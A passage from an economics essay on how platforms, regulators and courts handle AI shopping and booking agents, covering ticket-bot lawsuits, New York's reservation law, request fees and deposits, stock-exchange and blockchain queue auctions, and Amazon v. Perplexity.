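The FTC makes a related claim against Ticketmaster and its owner, Live Nation, in its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalties, And Other Relief* (2025), which seven states joined. In September 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the case. The main allegations, listed in Houghton's *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules* (2026), are that Ticketmaster ignored brokers' fake accounts, deliberately avoided stronger defences and gave brokers software for managing the tickets they resold, while collecting a fee on both the first sale and the resale.

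Live Nation denies wrongdoing and raises 16 defences in its answer, according to *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act* (Houghton, 2026). In the one most interesting for market design, Live Nation argues that the Act punishes people for getting around a seller's controls, so a seller with no purchase limits or other controls can't be liable because there is nothing to get around. Live Nation warns that penalising sellers with imperfect controls would give them a reason to drop those controls.

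This argument holds if a seller is liable every time a broker gets past its limits. But the FTC alleges more than that, and a ruling that covered only sellers who knowingly help brokers would give an honest seller little reason to abandon its limits. Live Nation also says it has spent over $1 billion on fighting scalpers since 2010 and blocked nearly 260 million bot attempts a day in 2025. The figure for blocked attempts has the same weakness as sneaker companies' claims about their defences.

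The Act's effect on personal agents is unclear. An agent that buys two tickets for its user, within the limit and by a route the seller permits, bypasses no controls. If the same agent slips past a check meant to keep software out of the queue, the Act's wording on the order of purchase might cover it. Five agents using five accounts for one fan would look more like Key. Restaurant tables and sneakers fall outside the Act because it covers only event tickets.

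### New York's law on restaurant reservations

New York passed a separate law for restaurants. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2024 to end what her office called a black market that charged diners before they even entered a restaurant (Spectrum News 13, 2024). It took effect in February 2025.

The law applies to any website or app that offers or arranges restaurant reservations and is not owned by the restaurant. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *Unauthorized restaurant reservations*, such a service may not "list, advertise, promote, or sell" a restaurant's reservations without a written agreement. Services that a restaurant or its booking platform has authorised are exempt. The penalty is up to $1,000 per restaurant per day, so a site that listed 50 restaurants without permission for 30 days could owe up to $1.5 million.

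The lawyer Weiss (2025) notes in *New York Curbs Scalping of Restaurant Reservations* that the law bans only unauthorised listing and selling on a website or app. It doesn't apply to a diner who sells a reservation to a colleague at work.

Jackson asked in October 2026 whether AI reservation apps are legal in New York. The law's definition of who it covers seems broad enough to include the company behind a personal agent, since the company does arrange reservations. But the ban covers only four activities, and an agent that books a free table in its user's own name isn't obviously doing any of them. A company that advertised its agent as a way into a particular restaurant might be promoting that restaurant's reservations. The bill's official title, printed in the New York State Senate's *restaurant reservation anti-piracy act*, uses the broader word "arranging" for unauthorised reservations,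 which a restaurant could cite to argue that the ban applies. An agent that books through Resy's ChatGPT service is safer, because Resy has authorised that route.

Even on a broad reading, the law does little about crowding. It targets third-party businesses that deal in restaurant reservations, and 2,000 agents that check every 18 seconds on behalf of real diners don't need to sell anything. Resy says that bans on unauthorised resale took effect in New York and Florida in 2025 and that more are coming. Listings on resale sites could help show whether fewer reservations are now being sold.

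### A price for every check

A large advantage of charging for requests over capping them is that the site doesn't need to know who is asking. Fifty accounts that send one request each pay as much as one account that sends fifty.

Suppose the restaurant keeps its first-come queue, and each diner now pays for their own agent's checks. As before, a check uses a tenth of a cent of computing and the 40 tables are worth $2,000 in total. With so many rivals, diners together spend nearly the whole prize. The fee changes what they spend it on:

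| Fee per check | Total checks | Spent on computing | Paid to the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| 0.9 cents | 200,000 | $200 | $1,800 |
| 9.9 cents | 20,000 | $20 | $1,980 |

The fee reduces waste because the site receives money that would have been spent on computing and can use it for something else. Diners are no better off, because in every row each one still spends about $1 for a 2% chance of a $50 table. In a ballot with one entry each, they would keep the combined $2,000.

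The site could return the money, but only in a way that doesn't depend on who wins or who checks most. A discount on the 40 winners' bills would raise the prize by the same amount and attract more checks. An equal payment to every diner who took part would avoid this, but it would bring back the problem of duplicate identities, since somebody with 50 accounts would collect 50 payments.

### Message fees on stock exchanges

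On a stock exchange, most messages post, change or withdraw quotes, and only a few lead to trades. In 2012 Canada's market regulator began charging trading firms based on the number of messages they sent, to recover the cost of monitoring busy markets. *Do Retail Traders Suffer from High Frequency Traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2013) found that firms that relied on heavy messaging then cut their activity, and spreads widened.

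A fee per message falls hardest on the traders who post quotes. Suppose a firm updates its quotes 100 times for every 100 shares it trades, and the regulator charges a twentieth of a cent per message. The fee comes to five cents, or 0.05 cents a share. If the firm previously earned half a cent a share, it has to widen its spread by a tenth to earn the same. A rival who trades against outdated quotes may send only one message for each attempt, so the same fee barely affects it. The quoting firm could save money by updating less often, but its quotes would then stay out of date for longer, giving the rival more time to trade against them.

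A hotel marketplace would make the same mistake if it charged for every message. Hotels would update their prices less often, and agents would find more rooms listed at outdated rates. A fee on booking attempts would discourage the crowding without charging hotels for keeping their prices accurate. Polymarket similarly charges traders who accept existing quotes.

### Bidding for a place in the queue

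Some blockchains go further and sell places in the queue to the highest bidders. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers maintain together. New transactions join the record in groups called blocks, and whoever assembles a block decides which transactions to include and in what order. Users attach a fee to each transaction, and a higher fee usually gets an earlier place.

In *Flash Boys 2.0* (2020), Daian and colleagues described how trading bots on the Ethereum blockchain used these fees to compete. Suppose a token is cheaper on one exchange than on another, and the first bot to trade on the difference gains $100. One bot offers a $5 fee. A second sees the offer while the transaction is still waiting and bids $6, and they keep outbidding each other until somebody completes the block. Daian and colleagues called these contests priority gas auctions, after "gas", the network's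 unit of computing work.

The losing bidder may still pay part of its fee, because its transaction can go into the block and fail. If the bids end at $60 and $55, and the failed transaction uses a fifth of the computing that a successful trade would need, the loser pays $11. The winner keeps $40 and the block's assembler collects $71, which add up to the original $100 once the loser's $11 is subtracted. The contest therefore almost entirely transfers money between participants, whereas in the stock-market race the money went on cables and servers. Less is wasted, but the failed transaction still takes up space that another user would have paid for, and each bot still has a reason to buy faster connections so that it can answer the other's last bid.

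Selling the order of transactions also creates a new conflict of interest, because the seller can profit from using it. If a customer is about to make a large purchase that will push up a token's price, the assembler can buy just before the customer and sell just after. Aldridge describes the profits from controlling the order as an institutionalised form of trading ahead of customers, the practice that batch auctions were meant to remove. Daian and colleagues warned that if a past block contained a large enough profit opportunity, those who maintain the network might earn more by rewriting that block than by adding a new one, which would make the record unreliable.

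Later designs have fixed some of this. Ethereum bots can now send sealed bids through private channels, where a losing bid usually costs nothing. Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, used to process transactions in order of arrival, so bots competed on speed. Since 2025 it has auctioned access to a fast lane in one-minute slots. The winner's transactions go straight through, while everyone else's wait 200 milliseconds. Most of the proceeds go to a treasury that holders of Arbitrum's token control.

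### Who gets the money

In the stock-market model, such an auction would largely end the spending on speed but wouldn't reduce what investors pay. In the earlier example, six firms together spent $0.90 a minute on speed, and investors paid a half-spread of ten cents. If the exchange auctioned a fast lane instead, firms would bid up to $0.90 a minute for it, since that is what picking off the outdated quote is worth. The firm that posts quotes would still lose $0.90 a minute to whoever held the lane, so it would still charge investors ten cents, which would now fund the exchange's auction income instead of cables.

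The result changes if the exchange passes the money to the firm whose quote was out of date. The payment would then offset that firm's losses, and competition would push the half-spread towards zero, as a batch auction does. Some proposed designs for blockchain exchanges work this way. The difficulty is working out who lost and how much. An exchange can identify the owner of each outdated quote from its record of trades, but a restaurant can't easily tell how much each of the 1,960 diners without a table wanted one.

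If a restaurant booking site charged for priority access and kept the money, users of ordinary agents would wait longer because paying users would go first. The site would also earn more from the nights when tables were hardest to get.

### Choosing a cap, a deposit or a fee

The choice depends on what does the damage and whether the platform can tell one customer from another.

| Source of the harm | Rule | How to set it |
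|---|---|---|
| Too many requests, from customers the platform can tell apart | Cap | Above what nearly all genuine users need |
| Too many requests, from customers it can't tell apart | Fee per request | The cost that one more request imposes on others |
| Bookings that people hold and then drop | Refundable deposit | More than a spare booking is worth to its holder, but no more than an empty table costs the restaurant |

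Where a cap on requests works, it is a better first choice than a fee, because ordinary customers pay nothing. A fee also falls on people who have done no harm, so it works better as a small charge that agent companies can pay in bulk than as one that a diner has to approve each time.

Deposits discourage agents from hoarding reservations. Suppose holding a second restaurant in reserve for Saturday is worth $5 to a diner. If cancelling late means losing a $20 deposit, the second booking isn't worth keeping. A diner who books one table and has a 5% chance of falling ill loses only $1 on average. The cancellation deadline has to leave the restaurant time to fill the table again, because agents will hold all their bookings until just before it and then cancel the ones they don't need.

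The refund should also depend on a fact that nobody can dispute, such as the time of the cancellation. Barmann reports that Ashwin Deshmukh, co-owner of the Manhattan bistro Jean's, has received AI-written emails pleading to change a booking because someone is dying. Some of those stories may be true, but a restaurant can't use a moving letter to decide who deserves a refund when producing one takes no effort. It could instead let any diner transfer the deposit to another night once a year without giving a reason.

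A deposit does little to deter duplicate entries if everyone gets it back. Fifty entries at $20 tie up $1,000, but if the restaurant returns the money the next day, a reseller who borrows at 20% a year pays about 55 cents in interest. A student without a spare $20 can't enter. The restaurant would do better to take a deposit only from the 40 winners and keep it if the named person doesn't come.

How well a fee deters ticket resellers depends on their profit per ticket. REPS allegedly made about $6.50 a ticket on average, so an extra cost of $7 a ticket would have wiped out its overall profit. At the Beyoncé concert, it allegedly made $109 a ticket. A fee that large would stop the resellers, but it would also make the show too expensive for many of the fans the low price was meant to help, so a concert like that needs a limit on tickets per person and a way to check that buyers comply.

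## Judging whether a platform will adopt better rules

A ballot or a cap helps only if the platform adopts it, and the platform may prefer the market as it is. Economists proposed frequent batch auctions for stock exchanges more than a decade ago, but the largest exchanges still process orders one at a time. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024) argue in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* that these exchanges have a financial reason to keep this system. The same reasoning helps predict what booking sites and online shops will do about AI agents.

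### What exchanges earn from the speed race

American stock exchanges charge very little for a trade. Budish and colleagues estimate from company accounts and price lists for 2015 that the average fee is $0.0001 per share on each side, so an investor who buys 1,000 shares for $100,000 pays ten cents. Websites that sell event tickets or rent out holiday homes commonly take 10% to 30%. Stock exchanges can't charge nearly that much because every share can trade on every exchange and brokers can easily compare all the prices, so an exchange that raised its fee would lose orders to the others.

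Exchanges make money by selling speed. A trader who wants to pick off outdated quotes on Nasdaq needs a server next to Nasdaq's computers, and only Nasdaq can rent out that space. Exchanges also sell fast data feeds. The three main exchange groups earned between $675 million and $790 million from these services in 2015, several times their income from trading fees. If that income kept growing by 10% a year, it reached $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion in 2022.

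Batching orders wouldn't eliminate all of an exchange's revenue from data and connections, since trading firms would still want data and a reliable connection. But Nasdaq once offered four grades of connection, the best of which was about two microseconds faster than the cheapest and cost about ten times as much, according to its competitor IEX. Few firms would pay that premium if their orders had to wait for the end of a batch anyway.

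An exchange could still gain by being the only one to offer batches. Suppose three exchanges share the market equally in the earlier example, where six fast firms compete for a prize of $0.90 a minute. In the model, the three exchanges can collect at most 30% of the prize by selling speed, because firms can threaten to move their quotes to another exchange.

| Exchanges using batches | Income of a batch exchange, per minute | Income of an ordinary exchange, per minute |
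|---|---|---|
| None | | Up to 9 cents each, from selling speed |
| One | More than 75 cents, from trading fees | Nothing |
| Two or three | Nothing | Nothing |

If only one exchange runs batch auctions, it attracts all the trading because its spreads are narrower, and it can charge for that advantage. Once a second exchange copies it, the two undercut each other's fees until neither earns anything, and both have lost their income from speed. An exchange that expects rivals to copy it quickly is better off keeping the speed race. With future income discounted at 5% a year, 75 cents a minute would have to last about two and a half years to make up for losing nine cents a minute forever. Budish and colleagues estimate that in practice one or two years without imitators might be enough.

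Investors could in theory set up a batch exchange themselves, but each loses only about half a basis point to the races, too little to justify the effort. The firms and exchanges that share the roughly $5 billion a year from the races have a strong incentive to protect that income.

### The exchanges that changed anyway

The obvious reply is that some exchanges did change. IEX and Canada's Alpha introduced delays, and BYX, a small American exchange, added periodic auctions.

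Budish and colleagues point out that in the United States the attempts came from newcomers such as IEX or from exchanges with a small market share, which had little speed income to lose. They also note that IEX and BYX addressed only part of the problem, perhaps because a modest change is less likely to provoke larger rivals. The Chicago Stock Exchange, also small, went further in 2017 and proposed a one-sided delay, which larger exchanges opposed. The owner of the New York Stock Exchange then bought the Chicago exchange and withdrew the proposal in 2018.

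This pattern supports the theory about who will innovate, though it rests on only a few cases. It doesn't test the more optimistic prediction that a full solution would win the market, because no large American exchange has tried one. The theory also doesn't prove that the big exchanges are holding back to protect their income. They may sincerely believe that batches would make trading worse, as Citadel Securities and Aldridge argue. Sometimes the regulator is the obstacle, as when the SEC refused EDGA's request for a four-millisecond delay.

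### A shop's version of the calculation

An online shop may earn money from the way people shop now, even though it doesn't rent out space beside its servers. Suppose a shop makes $3 on an average order and another $2 from advertisers whose products the customer sees before checkout. An agent that goes straight to the right product brings in only the $3. If the shop blocks the agent, some customers will come back and buy by hand, and each of their orders will bring in $5. Blocking earns the shop more if over 60% of them return. If the agent's maker also takes a $1 commission from the shop, that threshold falls to 40%.

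A shop where people already have accounts, saved cards and free delivery can expect many of them to return, while a small shop they had never heard of can expect almost none. Investors should check their estimates of what agents will cost retailers against this share, because treating every agent's order as lost advertising income ignores orders the shop would never have received otherwise.

The calculation fits the first big split among retailers. In September 2026 Amazon banned Muse while Shopify, which provides the software for many smaller shops, allowed it, as Goswami (2026) reported in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*. The calculation fits Walmart less well, because Walmart also sells advertising on its site yet welcomes agents, according to Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026). Walmart may hope to gain the customers Amazon turns away.

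### Who keeps agents out

Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes a pop-up telling users that access by an "unauthorized AI agent" violates the terms they agreed to. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details and copies data from their accounts. Its spokesperson compared shopping agents to food-delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

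eBay's user agreement had already banned agents that order without human review, but Muse could still browse. Apetrei (2026), in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta's Muse*, tells of a user whose agent compiled a daily list of watches for sale there until it reported that eBay had blocked it. In tests by The Verge, Muse sometimes sent users to other sites that copied eBay's listings. eBay wouldn't say whether it had introduced new limits and called its approach to outside agents selective.

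Other companies followed that autumn. *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)* (Neely, 2026) summarises reports that Delta stops agents from booking flights and that JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab keep them out of customers' accounts. American Express warned cardholders that agents signing in with their passwords might lose access. The kitchenware retailer Williams Sonoma also banned AI shoppers, and its own assistant, Olive, looks likely to be the only agent allowed on its site, according to KQED's *Too Many Bots in the Kitchen?* (2026).

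A website may block an AI agent even if the company hasn't banned agents. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, explains that security systems can mistake agents for scrapers, programs that copy pages in bulk. Reports of blocks at Cars.com and Amtrak come from users, who can't easily tell a mistaken block from a deliberate ban. A count of hostile companies based on such reports would probably be too high.

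Several companies generally restrict agents but admit some through a route they control. Yelp sells access with its data licence, and Resy bans bots but takes bookings through ChatGPT. Neely reports that Google automatically enrolled Shopify merchants in its agent checkout.

### Weighing the reasons

Security is the most convincing reason for a bank, where one mistake can empty an account, but a weaker one for a shop that only lets an agent look at watches. Meta says Muse can use a stored password without seeing it, which would reduce the risk of a leak but not the risk that the agent does something its user didn't want.

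Server load is a better reason for a shop to offer agents an approved connection than to ban them. The load is substantial if agent traffic is growing anywhere near as fast as the hundredfold rise Cheq measured. But a shop can cap requests, and an agent that queries a database directly needs far less computing than one that opens page after page.

Amazon told a court that an agent might not choose the best price or delivery method. That can happen, and in experiments language models have favoured products because they were in the top row. But Amazon's own page also steers shoppers, and customers who dislike an agent's choices can stop using the agent.

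Companies seldom cite lost advertising, though Amazon does complain that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages. Amazon's opponents readily cite advertising. In the lawsuit described below, the AI company Perplexity argued that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with ads (Atkins 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

The main argument on the other side is that customers should be free to choose who shops for them. If someone may send an assistant to a shop with a list, it seems odd to forbid them from sending software. Meta makes the commercial case that a site that turns away a personal agent also turns away the customer behind it. The comparison with a human assistant has limits, since a person can't visit ten thousand shops in a minute, and a shop can usually tell when a person has walked in.

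A company's response to an agent that resolves its objections helps to partly separate these motives. If the agent identifies itself, stays under a request cap and signs in without the customer's password, a company worried about security or load has little reason left to refuse it. A company that still refuses, while offering a similar agent of its own, is more likely to be protecting its income or its direct relationship with customers.

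### Amazon v. Perplexity

American courts have begun to decide how far the law helps a company keep agents out. The main case concerns Comet, a web browser that Perplexity released in 2025. It works like Google Chrome but has an optional assistant that can shop for the user.

Before the release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use its store. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of breaking an earlier promise and disguising Comet as Chrome. Browsers send websites a short line of text that identifies them. Perplexity chose not to add anything to that line to show that the assistant was active, information Amazon could have used to block it.

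If agents look like people using Chrome, a site can't cap each agent company's requests or hold a separate ballot for agents. But companies have little reason to identify their agents if sites will ban them. Sites may then add more tests to catch hidden agents, and people who shop by hand would have to pass them too.

The case has gone back and forth since:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Amazon sues under a federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and a similar Californian law. |
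| 9 March 2026 | A district judge orders Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon while the case continues. |
| 17 March | The federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, puts that order on hold. |
| 4 August | Three judges cancel the order. |
| August | Amazon asks the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless". |
| 10 September | The court refuses and leaves the August ruling in place. |
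| 21 September | Amazon files an amended complaint in the district court. |

The August ruling depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's own computer. When the user asks for a product, the assistant takes screenshots of Amazon's page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Writing for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Smith (2026) therefore concluded that it is the user who "accesses" Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool. Since the anti-hacking law punishes whoever gains access without permission, Amazon was unlikely to win its claim under that law.

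Smith also worried that Amazon's broad reading of the law could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity. He found Amazon's evidence of harm weak because its expert had identified only one security risk involving a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. He wrote that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice". The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, had joined the American Civil Liberties Union in urging the court to reject Amazon's reading.

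The ruling doesn't oblige Amazon to serve agents, and Amazon can still try to detect and block them. Smith expressly left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds. According to Constantin, Amazon's latest moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law. The amended complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers do. If Amazon can prove that those servers do more than the judges believed, it might revive the hacking claim, because the ruling applied only to the facts before the court.

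Muse could also fare worse than Comet in court. Its browser runs on a remote computer, not on the user's, so Meta would have a harder time arguing that only the user has entered Amazon's system. No court has decided that question, so forecasters shouldn't assume that the Perplexity ruling protects every agent.

### From paying for speed to paying for access

If sites can choose which agents to admit, agent companies may compete less on speed and more on access. They would pay for an approved connection or a place at the front of the queue, much as trading firms pay to put their servers beside an exchange's.

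The earlier example of 40 restaurant tables shows how valuable first place could be. One company's agent serves 1,500 diners, another's serves 500, and the tables are worth $2,000 in total. If the booking site let one company's users choose first, they would take every table. Either company could justify paying up to $2,000 a night to be first instead of last, provided it could recover the money from its subscribers. A ballot would earn the site nothing, so a site that had sold such a contract would have the same reason to reject a ballot as a stock exchange has to reject batches.

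American law requires exchanges' fees to be fair and not unreasonably discriminatory, so an exchange can't simply sell one firm the only fast connection. Online shops and booking sites have no such general duty, so exclusive deals between one site and one agent company are a greater risk there.

So far, there is evidence that platforms charge for access or approve who gets it, but not that they give partners priority. Yelp charges for a licence, and Resy and several ticket companies have chosen partners. The public reports don't describe any of them serving a partner's agent before a person or a rival agent that asked earlier.

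Access fees probably won't spread evenly either. Competition drives down the price of anything available elsewhere, as it did with trading fees. Dozens of shops sell the same toaster, so a shop that charged agents for admission would lose the sale to one that didn't. Shops may even pay the agent's maker a commission, which is how Meta plans to fund Muse. But a table at a particular restaurant may be available only through one booking site, and that site could charge for access as Nasdaq does. The forecast that agents will pay for access is therefore most plausible for scarce goods sold in only one place, and for information that other sites don't have, like Yelp's reviews.

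A platform's records could show whether the shift is happening:

| Measure | If speed decides | If access decides |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents want the last table | The earlier request wins | The approved agent wins even when it asks later |
| Where agent companies increase spending | Servers and faster models | Licences and partnerships |
| Where the platform's income grows | Fees on sales | Fees for connections or priority |
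| Terms offered to agents | The same limits for all | Early release, higher caps or reserved stock for some |

The first row needs care, because approved agents could get more tables by running into fewer errors. If they send half of all requests and get two-thirds of the tables, that may only mean the site's security system rejects half of the other requests. A fairer comparison includes only requests that reached the booking system while the table was still free. With a restaurant's permission, a researcher could also have an ordinary agent request a table one second before an approved one, and repeat this a few hundred times. If the approved agent usually won, the site would be selling priority.

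### When to leave the rule to the platform

In 2014 Mary Jo White, then chair of the SEC, said she was wary of prescribing a trading speed and preferred competitive solutions. Budish and colleagues reply that competition may not produce a solution, but that a regulator could encourage one without a mandate. It could protect the first exchange to adopt batches from imitators for a year or two, or make approval cheaper and more predictable (IEX reportedly raised over $100 million before it became an exchange). In 2019 the SEC moved in this direction by inviting new designs for trading rarely traded shares and signalling that it might give an exchange that tried one exclusive trading in those shares.

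For a market with AI agents, a regulator could ask:

1. What income would the platform lose under the better rule? A booking site that earns the same fee per diner however it fills its tables has little reason to resist a ballot. One that sells priority does, and so does a ticket company that collects a second fee on resale, which is part of the government's complaint against Ticketmaster.
2. Can the people who bear the cost leave? A shopper can buy a toaster elsewhere, but a fan can't see the same concert through another seller. The case for leaving the rule to the platform is much stronger for toasters.
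3. Would a rival with a better rule win customers, and could it keep them for long enough to recover its costs? If copying is the only obstacle, temporary protection or a subsidy may be enough.
4. Does the platform run its own agent? If so, the regulator can ask it to publish the conditions for admission and apply them to its own agent as well. A bank could still insist on strict security, but it would have to meet the same standard.
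5. Can anyone outside the platform measure the harm? If not, the regulator should first demand the records, as Britain's Financial Conduct Authority did in London.
6. Is the harm larger than the cost of preventing it? A rule that costs a small restaurant $5,000 a year to follow isn't worth imposing to save its diners $1,000, even if the restaurant would never adopt it voluntarily.
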